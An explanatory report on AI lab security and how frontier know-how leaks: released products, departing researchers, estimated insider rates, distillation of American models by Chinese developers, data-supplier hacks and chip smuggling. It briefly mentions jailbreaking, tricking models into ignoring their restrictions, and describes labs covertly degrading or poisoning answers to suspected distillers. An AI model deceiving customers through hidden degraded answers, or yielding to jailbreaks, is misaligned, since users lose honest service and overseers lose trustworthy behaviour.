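Releasing a product gives away part of the secret. Once customers can use a model, rivals know that what it does is possible and can fund an approach they might otherwise have considered too risky. How much a release reveals depends on the insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a subtle training trick, which leaves no obvious sign in the finished product, with the concept of reasoning models, which outsiders easily noticed and reverse-engineered.

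A reasoning model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. The company disclosed that it had taught o1 to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that o1 did better both with more of this training and with more time to think. It withheld the algorithm, the training problems and how it scored answers. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full reasoning.

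So a rival knew roughly what OpenAI had done and that it had worked, but had to infer the details. Many of the methods were already public. Researchers had trained models to check solutions to maths problems in 2021, and others had shown by 2022 that models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out.

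DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1. On 20 January 2025 it released the full model, R1, with the weights and a paper explaining its fairly simple method. DeepSeek had mainly rewarded the model for correct final answers to problems that a program could check, such as maths and coding. The paper also described two more complicated approaches that had failed. Any lab could now read about a method that gave results similar to o1's. OpenAI had tried to keep its own method secret, and has not confirmed how closely the two match.

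OpenAI's models may also have helped. The Decoder reports accusations that DeepSeek used their outputs to develop R1, and how much this contributed is disputed. But the published research, DeepSeek's own algorithm and OpenAI's announcement together largely explain R1, and no public evidence shows that DeepSeek needed a spy inside OpenAI.

DeepSeek needed more than an idea to build V3. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run, not counting earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite outside analysts who estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

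DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI released o1's preview. OpenAI's advantage from the method lasted longer than that, because the company had it for some time before the preview, though outsiders don't know when its researchers first got it to work. R1 also didn't bring DeepSeek level with OpenAI, which had already announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024.

Tenting presumably helped keep the details of Strawberry from spreading while OpenAI was developing it, but it couldn't do much once the company began selling the resulting model. A lab could keep such a secret longer by using the model only internally, though it would give up the revenue, which helps most labs pay for the next model.

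### How long a secret lasts

An insight can lose its value because something better replaces it or because a rival finds it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years, but they offer no measurements. Good measurements may not exist, because outsiders can tell how long a secret lasted only after it comes out, and a count of known cases would leave out the secrets that have lasted longest. The four-month figure for reasoning models is a poor guide to other methods, because reasoning models are unusually easy to notice.

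In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much difference company-specific methods make. They used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, progress shared by all developers, the company that built the model, and features of that particular model.

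At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. Progress shared across the field contributed a further factor of 7.5. Some companies got up to 61 times as much from the same compute as others, but these differences mattered most for small, cheap models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute, and that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume.

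This is some evidence against relying on secret algorithms for a lead at the very top, though it is weaker than it first appears. The company effect includes everything a developer does consistently better than others, from choosing data to engineering, so it doesn't measure secrets alone. It is also very uncertain for the companies that matter most here. The regression implies that OpenAI got about ten times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times as much, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. OpenAI and some of its competitors don't publish how much compute they use, so the study relied on outside estimates for several important models.

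The main analysis by Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, so it doesn't cover a new method that had just made a large difference. When they added the ten reasoning models in their data, including o1, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but explained less of the progress. The regression can't show how long a company's advantage lasts, because it gives each company a single fixed effect for the whole period.

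Economic models of AI progress often avoid the question by assuming that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this assumption, which it acknowledges is a simplification, to study how models built on small budgets catch up with the frontier. If leading companies keep some innovations secret, everyone else's progress could slow substantially. According to the paper, followers would still catch up in the long run as long as the field continues to share some progress. Strategists who want security to protect a lead are usually thinking of a shorter period, perhaps a few years, over which a slower spread of ideas could matter a good deal.

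## Can researchers' knowledge be kept inside a lab or a country?

Much of what makes an AI researcher valuable is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that documents don't fully convey. Someone who has supervised several large training runs may sense early on that a new one is going wrong without being able to explain how. Researchers who resign take that skill with them, along with everything they remember of the lab's plans and results. The plans may be out of date within a year, but the skill lasts much longer. A spy who stays at the lab can keep reporting new results, but their notes convey little of the skill.

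Lab security is mainly designed to stop people from passing on secrets illegally. But much of the knowledge that people take with them leaves legally, when they change employers or move back to their home country.

### Changing jobs

The specialists Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could get secrets out of a lab's former employees. Some former employees talk for ideological reasons or to get ahead at a competitor. The suggested remedies are confidentiality agreements, checks when staff leave, and warnings about the consequences of sharing. These may stop someone from leaving with a laptop full of code, but former employees will still remember what they learned.

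American trade-secret law protects files better than it protects what researchers remember. A company can sue over information that is valuable because it is secret, provided that the company took reasonable steps to protect it. Memorized information can qualify, but its theft is much harder to prove. If an engineer downloads thousands of files in the week before resigning, the company's servers will probably have a record, but there is no record of which failed experiments the engineer remembers. A competitor that later uses one of the company's methods can say that it discovered the method independently, which the law allows. The law also lets people use their general skill and experience in a new job, and in such a young field these are hard to distinguish from a former employer's secrets.

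Two lawsuits by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, illustrate the difference. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI's staff to get its secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI, as distinct from the people it had hired, but she let xAI submit a new version.

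Most of the leading American labs are in California, which voids almost all non-compete agreements (contracts in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving). Its courts also refuse to block a move merely because the new job would tempt someone to use what they know. A researcher can therefore leave one lab and immediately join its main competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year. A year's wait protects insights that go out of date within months fairly well, but it does much less to keep a researcher's skills from a competitor.

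Researchers who move between American labs don't directly give China anything, but they spread each lab's secrets among several companies, and a foreign intelligence service only needs to get into the least secure one. They also spread good ideas, which probably speeds up American progress as a whole. If California allowed non-competes, its labs could keep secrets from each other for longer, but contracts and American court orders are hard to enforce against someone who now works in Beijing.

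### Going home

A lab at SL5 can protect its weights, but it can't stop researchers from resigning and moving abroad. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu, a top OpenAI researcher, left for the Chinese internet company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi.

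Relatively few established Chinese researchers have left American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025) tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American universities or companies in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still doing research at American institutions, according to The Star (*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025). That is a loss of a little over 2% a year. At that rate, a lab with 400 researchers from China would lose about nine a year, not all of them to China.

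Younger researchers may be more likely to return to China because they have better options there than their predecessors had. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but China now has many opportunities to work at the forefront. At NeurIPS, a major AI conference, Chinese companies including Ant Group and Kuaishou ran booths to recruit returnees. A doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 30% of the AI researchers around them go back. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* also reports a growing number of returns and attributes it to competitive salaries, research funding and government incentives.

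DeepSeek shows how much a Chinese developer can do with people who have worked only in China. In a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 people behind DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had also done so.

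Another 80 had been at an American institution at some point. They were the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China. Many of their stays were short. In the first version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025), Johnston and Zegart found that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the US. Many of those ties were presumably to universities, which publish most of their findings and fall outside lab security.

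Of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. This doesn't show that most Chinese researchers in the United States go home, because people who write papers for DeepSeek mostly live in China, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone who stayed abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample has the opposite bias, because everyone in it already had a position in the United States.

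China is also producing more AI researchers at home. In 2019, 29% of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS had begun their careers in China. By 2025 half had, while the share who began in the United States had fallen from 20% to 12%. At a global AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for more than half of the papers, compared with about 32% for the United States, according to The Star's *Basically a Chinese racket* (2026). Paper counts don't show who has the best ideas, especially since the leading American labs keep many of theirs secret. But as China trains more good researchers at home, it depends less on those who return.

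### How many spies should a lab expect?

At Dean's guess of one compromised person in 200, or 0.5%, the chance of at least one insider among *n* people with access is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, provided that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. His guess covers people whom someone has coerced as well as spies. The table gives this chance for Dean's starting rate and for two others:

| People with access | 0.1% compromised | 0.5% compromised | 1% compromised |
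|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 18% |

Dean expects the rate to double to 1% in 2026 as China takes more interest, and the number of people with access to double to about 2,000. That would mean about 20 insiders at a single company.

The evidence for the 0.5% is very weak. Dean describes it as roughly consistent with the number of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. That is a single case, and it includes only the spies who were discovered. The rate also depends heavily on who is counted. At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers. Five spies among that many would be a rate of about 0.004%, which would give a lab with 1,000 people only a 4% chance of containing one. Dean is right to leave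 out the construction workers, who had few secrets to pass on, but nobody can say exactly who else should be left out.

Conditions have also changed since the 1940s, in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Many of the atomic spies acted out of sympathy with communism, at a time when the Soviet Union was an American ally, and fewer AI researchers are likely to feel that way about China. But the FBI checked everyone on the Manhattan Project, while AI labs have hired people from around the world with much less scrutiny. Some of their staff have relatives in China whom the authorities could threaten.

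Respondents to Dean's smaller workshop poll put roughly even odds on there being a spy or coerced person among 200 government researchers, which works out to about 0.35% per person. This isn't independent confirmation, because the respondents were guessing too.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If each insider recruited a friend, so that insiders always came in pairs, the same 0.5% rate would give a group of 200 a 39% chance of containing any insiders, down from 63%, but a group with any would have at least two. Cutting the number of people with access may also reduce the risk by less than the table's figures. If only 100 people know the secrets, an intelligence service can concentrate on them, which makes each one more likely to give in. Dean assumes that stricter controls on staff roughly cancel out this extra effort.

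### The claim that Chinese spies are already inside

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that he was 90% sure China had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the main stage of training a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September over what he saw as the companies' reckless race towards superintelligence. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said that people inside the companies talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, though he takes the matter seriously. He named no suspects and said he didn't want a witch hunt.

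Coxon offered no evidence for the claim that China has planted spies at two American AI giants, according to 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a report from Taiwan. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible. Triolo has a point, because an accusation that names nobody can put every Chinese colleague under suspicion. Office talk is also poor evidence about spies, because they try hard to avoid their colleagues' notice.

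Still, the 90% isn't absurd. At Dean's starting rate, any lab with more than about 460 people with access has at least a 90% chance of containing an insider. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also said he assumes that spies have already obtained sensitive information from American AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* (March 2025). Amodei probably knows more than Coxon about security incidents at Anthropic, but he was asking the government for help at the time, and he gave no details either. In one known case, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

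Coxon also thinks a bigger American lead would be worth little, because China could steal the latest advances at any time and catch up. But if China already has spies in the labs, they haven't been enough to close the gap, since Chinese models still seem to be about half a year behind. Perhaps the spies see only part of the work, or Chinese developers lack the chips to make full use of what they learn. The gap might also have been wider without the spies.

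### Vetting people and shutting them out

Coxon's claims about hiring may be more reliable than his claims about spies. He says the companies don't run background checks on staff, even though they may be building something like a superweapon. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* lists his remedies, including mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. He admits he is not an expert on security procedures.

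RAND's insight security levels (ISLs) describe what stricter rules would involve. At ISL3 a lab screens new hires and uses software to look for unusual behaviour. At ISL4 staff have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel, and take holidays during which somebody else does their job and might notice something wrong. The lab also combines door records, travel, meetings and the content of messages to spot anyone acting out of character. At ISL5 it can forbid some staff to travel to risky places and may require them to live on site. Only people with a security clearance from a single country, such as the United States, may see the most sensitive insights.

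If vetting caught four out of five insiders, it would cut Dean's 0.5% to about 0.1%. A lab with 1,000 people would still have a 63% chance of containing an insider, while one with 200 would have an 18% chance. Vetting therefore helps most where few people have access. Its true success rate is unknown, and governments with far more experience still fail. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took a huge cache of secrets from the National Security Agency. According to Anne Neuberger, who was the agency's chief risk officer afterwards, it had to recognize that trusted insiders could be real threats and began monitoring staff extensively for unusual activity.

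AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or even years, and that investigators may interview an applicant's friends and relatives. Such a check might be impossible for many researchers from China, since American investigators can't easily question people there. A lab that required this check would exclude many of them even without a formal ban. Coxon thinks a ban on Chinese nationals is likely, which he finds sad because some of them are his friends.

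American labs could lose many of their top researchers if they barred Chinese nationals. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States, slightly more than the 37% who were American. Three years earlier the figures were 27% and 31%. MacroPolo counted leading researchers at all kinds of American institutions, so the 38% doesn't mean that almost 40% of the labs' employees are Chinese, as Antena 3 reported. MacroPolo also determined researchers' origin by where they took their first degree. Some of those from China have since become American citizens, so a ban by nationality would affect fewer than 38%. A rule that admitted only Americans would exclude many more, because a quarter of the top researchers came from neither country. The shares may have changed since 2022, as China now trains more leading researchers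 but also keeps more of them.

As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 people at a lab have access to its secrets, 380 of them are from China, and Dean's five insiders are all among the 380. Dismissing all 380 would remove five insiders and 375 honest researchers. If 30% of the honest ones went to China, the share in the Texas student's estimate, Chinese developers would gain about 110 people who know the lab's methods and can use them openly. Even if only 5% went, they would gain about 19, which is more than the number of insiders removed. Head counts don't settle the question, because a single insider can keep sending new results and might help steal the weights. But in its first year, a mass exclusion could easily give away more knowledge than it protected.

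The United States has made the mistake of driving a scientist to China before. Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. After five years under partial house arrest, he went to China and led its missile development. Hostile rhetoric can also drive people away, though not necessarily to China. A second AI researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and gave Anthropic's statements about China as one of his reasons.

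Excluding people by nationality would also miss many insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention sailors who passed information to China for bribes, and an intelligence service that can no longer recruit a lab's Chinese researchers can still offer money to anyone else who works there. They describe limiting access to cleared staff as a more direct but still imperfect defence against planted spies.

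A lab could apply the nationality rule only to new hires, or only to its most sensitive compartments. A rule for new hires avoids sending experienced staff to a rival, but it takes years to have much effect. If the rule covers only the 20 or so people who know a whole training recipe, the lab can move those it excludes to different work instead of dismissing them. But they would lose access to the lab's most important research, and some would probably leave for a company that let them do it.

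## Can a rival learn from a model's outputs and training data?

Anyone who can buy access to a model can use its answers to train another one. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require spying or stealing files. American labs forbid competitors from doing it, but they and the US government accuse Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale. A rival can also get training data by breaking into the firms that prepare it for the labs.

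### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In the method that Google researchers described in 2015, the student trains on the teacher's full output. To finish the sentence "The capital of Australia is", a language model gives every possible next word a probability, perhaps 90% for "Canberra" and 6% for "Sydney", and the student learns to match all of these probabilities. A paying customer usually sees only the word the model picks, so copying a competitor's product means training on its text, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as a form of synthetic data.

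A developer that wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs might go about it like this:

1. It collects tens of thousands of faulty programs, each with a description of what goes wrong.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, perhaps several times each, and stores the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers. For code it can run the repaired program and see whether it works. For tasks with no such test, it can have a model grade the answers.
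4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers, word by word, from the same descriptions.

After that, the developer usually trains the student with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving tasks itself. The student gets no reward until it solves a task, so it learns much faster if it starts with some of the teacher's skill.

The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade answers against a list of criteria. Other requests were meant to produce tens of thousands of new practice tasks. A student that practises on such tasks learns from its own attempts, so it could in principle overtake the teacher. A developer that only imitates will stay behind, but developers rarely rely on distillation alone. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,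 was therefore too confident when he said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026).

Distillation shortens the later stages of development, when a developer trains a model to reason, write code and use tools well. It does little to shorten pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a very large body of text. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of a competitor's answers would be less than 0.1% of that.

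Toner told the Senate that distillation can't steal a model wholesale. The student model trains on the teacher's answers, which show only how the teacher handled those particular prompts, and it can absorb only as much as its own size and pretraining allow. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the small models' answers compared well with ChatGPT's, but closer tests showed that the models had mostly picked up its style. Starting from a stronger base model helped far more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

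Even if a lab protects its weights and code perfectly, a rival can still learn from the model's answers, because the lab sends them out on purpose. A rival can also afford them. Anthropic counted 16 million suspicious exchanges with Claude. Suppose each answer was 1,000 to 10,000 tokens long. At $15 per million tokens, the list price of Anthropic's mid-range model in early 2026, the answers would have cost between $240,000 and $2.4 million. A leading lab spends far more than that on training a model.

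### The evidence against Chinese developers

Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February 2026. It said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
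| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with other customers' requests. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach.

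Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through data attached to their requests. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for chip export controls, which it says its findings support. It also didn't publish the underlying records. But its account is specific, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. OpenAI told Congress the same month that DeepSeek was trying to distil its models by "new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026). Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models.

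The White House followed with a memo on 23 April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, and of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The memo named no companies. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the administration promised to share information with the labs and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Kratsios also conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

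On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named and said that the six had taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They also said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 was out by early September, so Moonshot must have collected and used the data within about three months.

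Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. It updated both later that year, which may explain some of the discrepancy but not the "mid-2025" end date. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away for almost any use. These look like careless mistakes rather than inventions, and the agencies may have good intelligence that they can't publish. Still, the advisory is much better evidence that distillation happened than that it is the core of Chinese AI development.

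### The Chinese reply

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of double standards and of trying to monopolize computing power, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also objected to American companies' "overly broad geographic restrictions".

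The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 when fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from training on their models' answers. The ministry's complaint about geographic restrictions is weaker because, as Lohn told the congressional commission, China's own internet controls block American AI services.

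American officials call distillation theft, but Lohn said it was uncertain whether distillation breaks American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would require the government to list those responsible and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

When the journal Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that the web pages it had used to train the base model included some text written by other companies' models.

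### How much it helps

DeepSeek's R1 paper reports an experiment on whether distillation passes on skills that a model learned by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba in two ways. After large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, the model solved 47% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. When it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it solved 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Distillation therefore passed on most of R1's skill on this test, and it worked better than training the model directly with reinforcement learning.

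Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size on just 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. Its score on the same contest, which has only 30 problems, rose from 27% (eight correct answers) to 50% (15). A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model probably had most of the knowledge already and learned to use it in longer chains of reasoning. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude may therefore have helped DeepSeek more than their small share of Anthropic's total suggests.

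In both experiments the student model had access to the teacher's full reasoning. American labs now mostly hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, which makes imitation harder. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers Claude had already given. Such a reconstruction may leave out the false starts that help a student model learn to catch its own mistakes. Hiding the reasoning does less to protect coding skills, because the customer still sees every command the model runs and every file it changes.

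Opinions differ on how much distillation helps rivals. The three agencies say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but give no figures. Toner thinks the public evidence doesn't show how much it matters, and that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow so quickly. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that people oversell the effect. It says a frontier model's answers are a very efficient way to get a student model's reasoning started, but that Chinese progress wouldn't slow much without them.

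Chinese developers can also distill from models that aren't American. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT for this purpose. A developer that lost access to American models could switch to Kimi or GLM, which are about half a year behind. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback if distillation were permanently cut off, mainly for independent labs such as Moonshot, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

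None of them estimates the effect in months. A reasonable guess is that losing access to American models tomorrow would delay the companies that rely on them most by one to three months. That delay could grow or shrink as training methods change. If most progress comes from reinforcement learning, more of what makes the labs' models better will show in their answers. If it comes mainly from much larger pretrained models, a rival with fewer chips won't be able to build a student model big enough to benefit fully from those answers.

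Distillation also transfers some skills better than others. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5, but K3 still did far worse than the leading American models in the government's tests of offensive hacking. One reason may be that American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a distiller with fewer answers to train on.

### Defences and what they cost

Labs can start by checking who their customers are. Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers most often used these to set up false accounts. Honest students, researchers and small companies now have to prove who they are, but a reseller can get around the checks by paying someone with genuine papers to open an account.

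Labs detect distillers by looking for unusual patterns of use, since a single request from a distiller looks harmless. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the signs in the agencies' advisory, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit. Many honest customers who run automated software would show the same signs. If a lab had ten million accounts and 24,000 belonged to distillers, a detector that caught 90% of the distillers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 21,600 distillers and 100,000 honest customers. Toner warned the Senate that many available measures would probably block legitimate use.

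Labs can also make the answers less useful to distillers. The agencies recommend that labs vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit how deeply the model reasons, or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. In confirmed cases, labs can alter the answers without telling the customer. According to Lohn, code that leaked from Anthropic in early 2026 contained a routine meant to poison models trained to copy its product. Because these measures are secret, an honest company suspected by mistake won't know why its answers got worse and can't appeal. The agencies say the Chinese companies watch for such measures by testing the quality of the answers they receive, and switch automatically to another supplier when one blocks them.

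Hiding the model's reasoning affects every customer a little, because it makes it harder to find where an answer went wrong. Sharing information between labs has little effect on customers and would help against resellers that use several labs at once. Toner says the companies already share some information, but their lawyers tell them to limit it for fear of breaking competition law. She wants the Justice Department to clarify what they may do.

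All these measures make distillation slower and more expensive. They are unlikely to stop it as long as a lab sells its best model to millions of people, because a distiller needs only a tiny share of the traffic.

### Keeping the best model inside

A lab that doesn't sell a model stops outsiders from distilling it directly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. A few dozen known partners are much easier to check than millions of customers. A rival that wants to learn from such a model has to break into the lab or one of its partners.

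A lab that keeps a model to itself for six months delays distillation from it by six months, but loses six months of sales. The delay would slow Chinese developers only if the lab's competitors also withheld their models, since the six Chinese companies allegedly took data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If Anthropic withheld a model while OpenAI sold one that was nearly as good, Chinese developers would distil OpenAI's.

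Some of the withheld model's abilities may still leak through the models the lab sells. Labs routinely distil their best models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Google does with Gemini Flash. A rival that trains on the smaller model's answers then learns indirectly from the withheld model. The lab can prevent this by not using the withheld model to train its products, but that would make the products worse.

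An intruder could also copy the answers that the model gives to the lab's own staff. The output limits that protect weights don't help much here. At about 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would total 16 billion tokens of text. Copying that much text at 6 megabits a second would take a day, compared with two months for the weights. To stop this, the lab would need to control what data leaves the building as well as how fast. The intruder would get only the answers to questions that staff had already asked, unless they could also query the model. But in a lab that uses AI for most of its research, those answers would include much of the research itself.

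### Leaks through data suppliers

A rival can also target the firms that sell training data to the labs. Hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor in April 2026. Mercor supplies several of the leading American labs, so the hackers could reach material from all of them at once. Four terabytes of plain text would be over 600 billion words, far more than Mercor's experts could have written, so most of the data must be something else, such as recordings or database copies. Toner didn't link the hackers to China.

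Training data from such firms can be worth more to a rival than a model's answers. Human experts can write solutions to problems that no model has solved yet, and a task with a grading scheme lets the rival's model practise by itself. The data also shows which skills a lab is paying to improve. But a rival can commission similar data. Interconnected says the business has low margins and few barriers to entry, and predicts that Chinese suppliers will meet the demand. Stealing such data saves a rival money and perhaps some months of work on particular skills.

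A lab can hold its suppliers to its own security standard and divide the work among several of them, so that no single breach exposes everything. But it can't hide the tasks from the people who write and grade them. Many of them are freelancers who work from home, and a rival could sign up as one.

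## Does hardware leak too, and does lab security reach it?

A rival that has a lab's methods and data still needs chips, and most chips and chip-making secrets belong to companies other than AI labs.

| What can leak | Who holds it | What an AI lab can protect |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Nvidia and other suppliers, server makers, distributors, data-centre owners | The chips in its own buildings |
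| Remote use of chips | Cloud companies around the world | Its own spare capacity, if it rents any out |
| Chip designs | Chip designers, including Google and other AI developers that design their own | Its own designs |
| Manufacturing know-how | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, the Dutch machine maker ASML, and their suppliers | Nothing |

The main barrier for hardware is therefore export controls, government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. The United States imposed broad controls on AI chips in 2022 and has changed them several times since.

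### Smuggled chips

In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to help fund the scheme. Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and sent them through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 1,700 chips.

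In a connected case, prosecutors allege that straw buyers got chips by claiming the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. No AI lab could have stopped either scheme, because the chips never passed through a lab.

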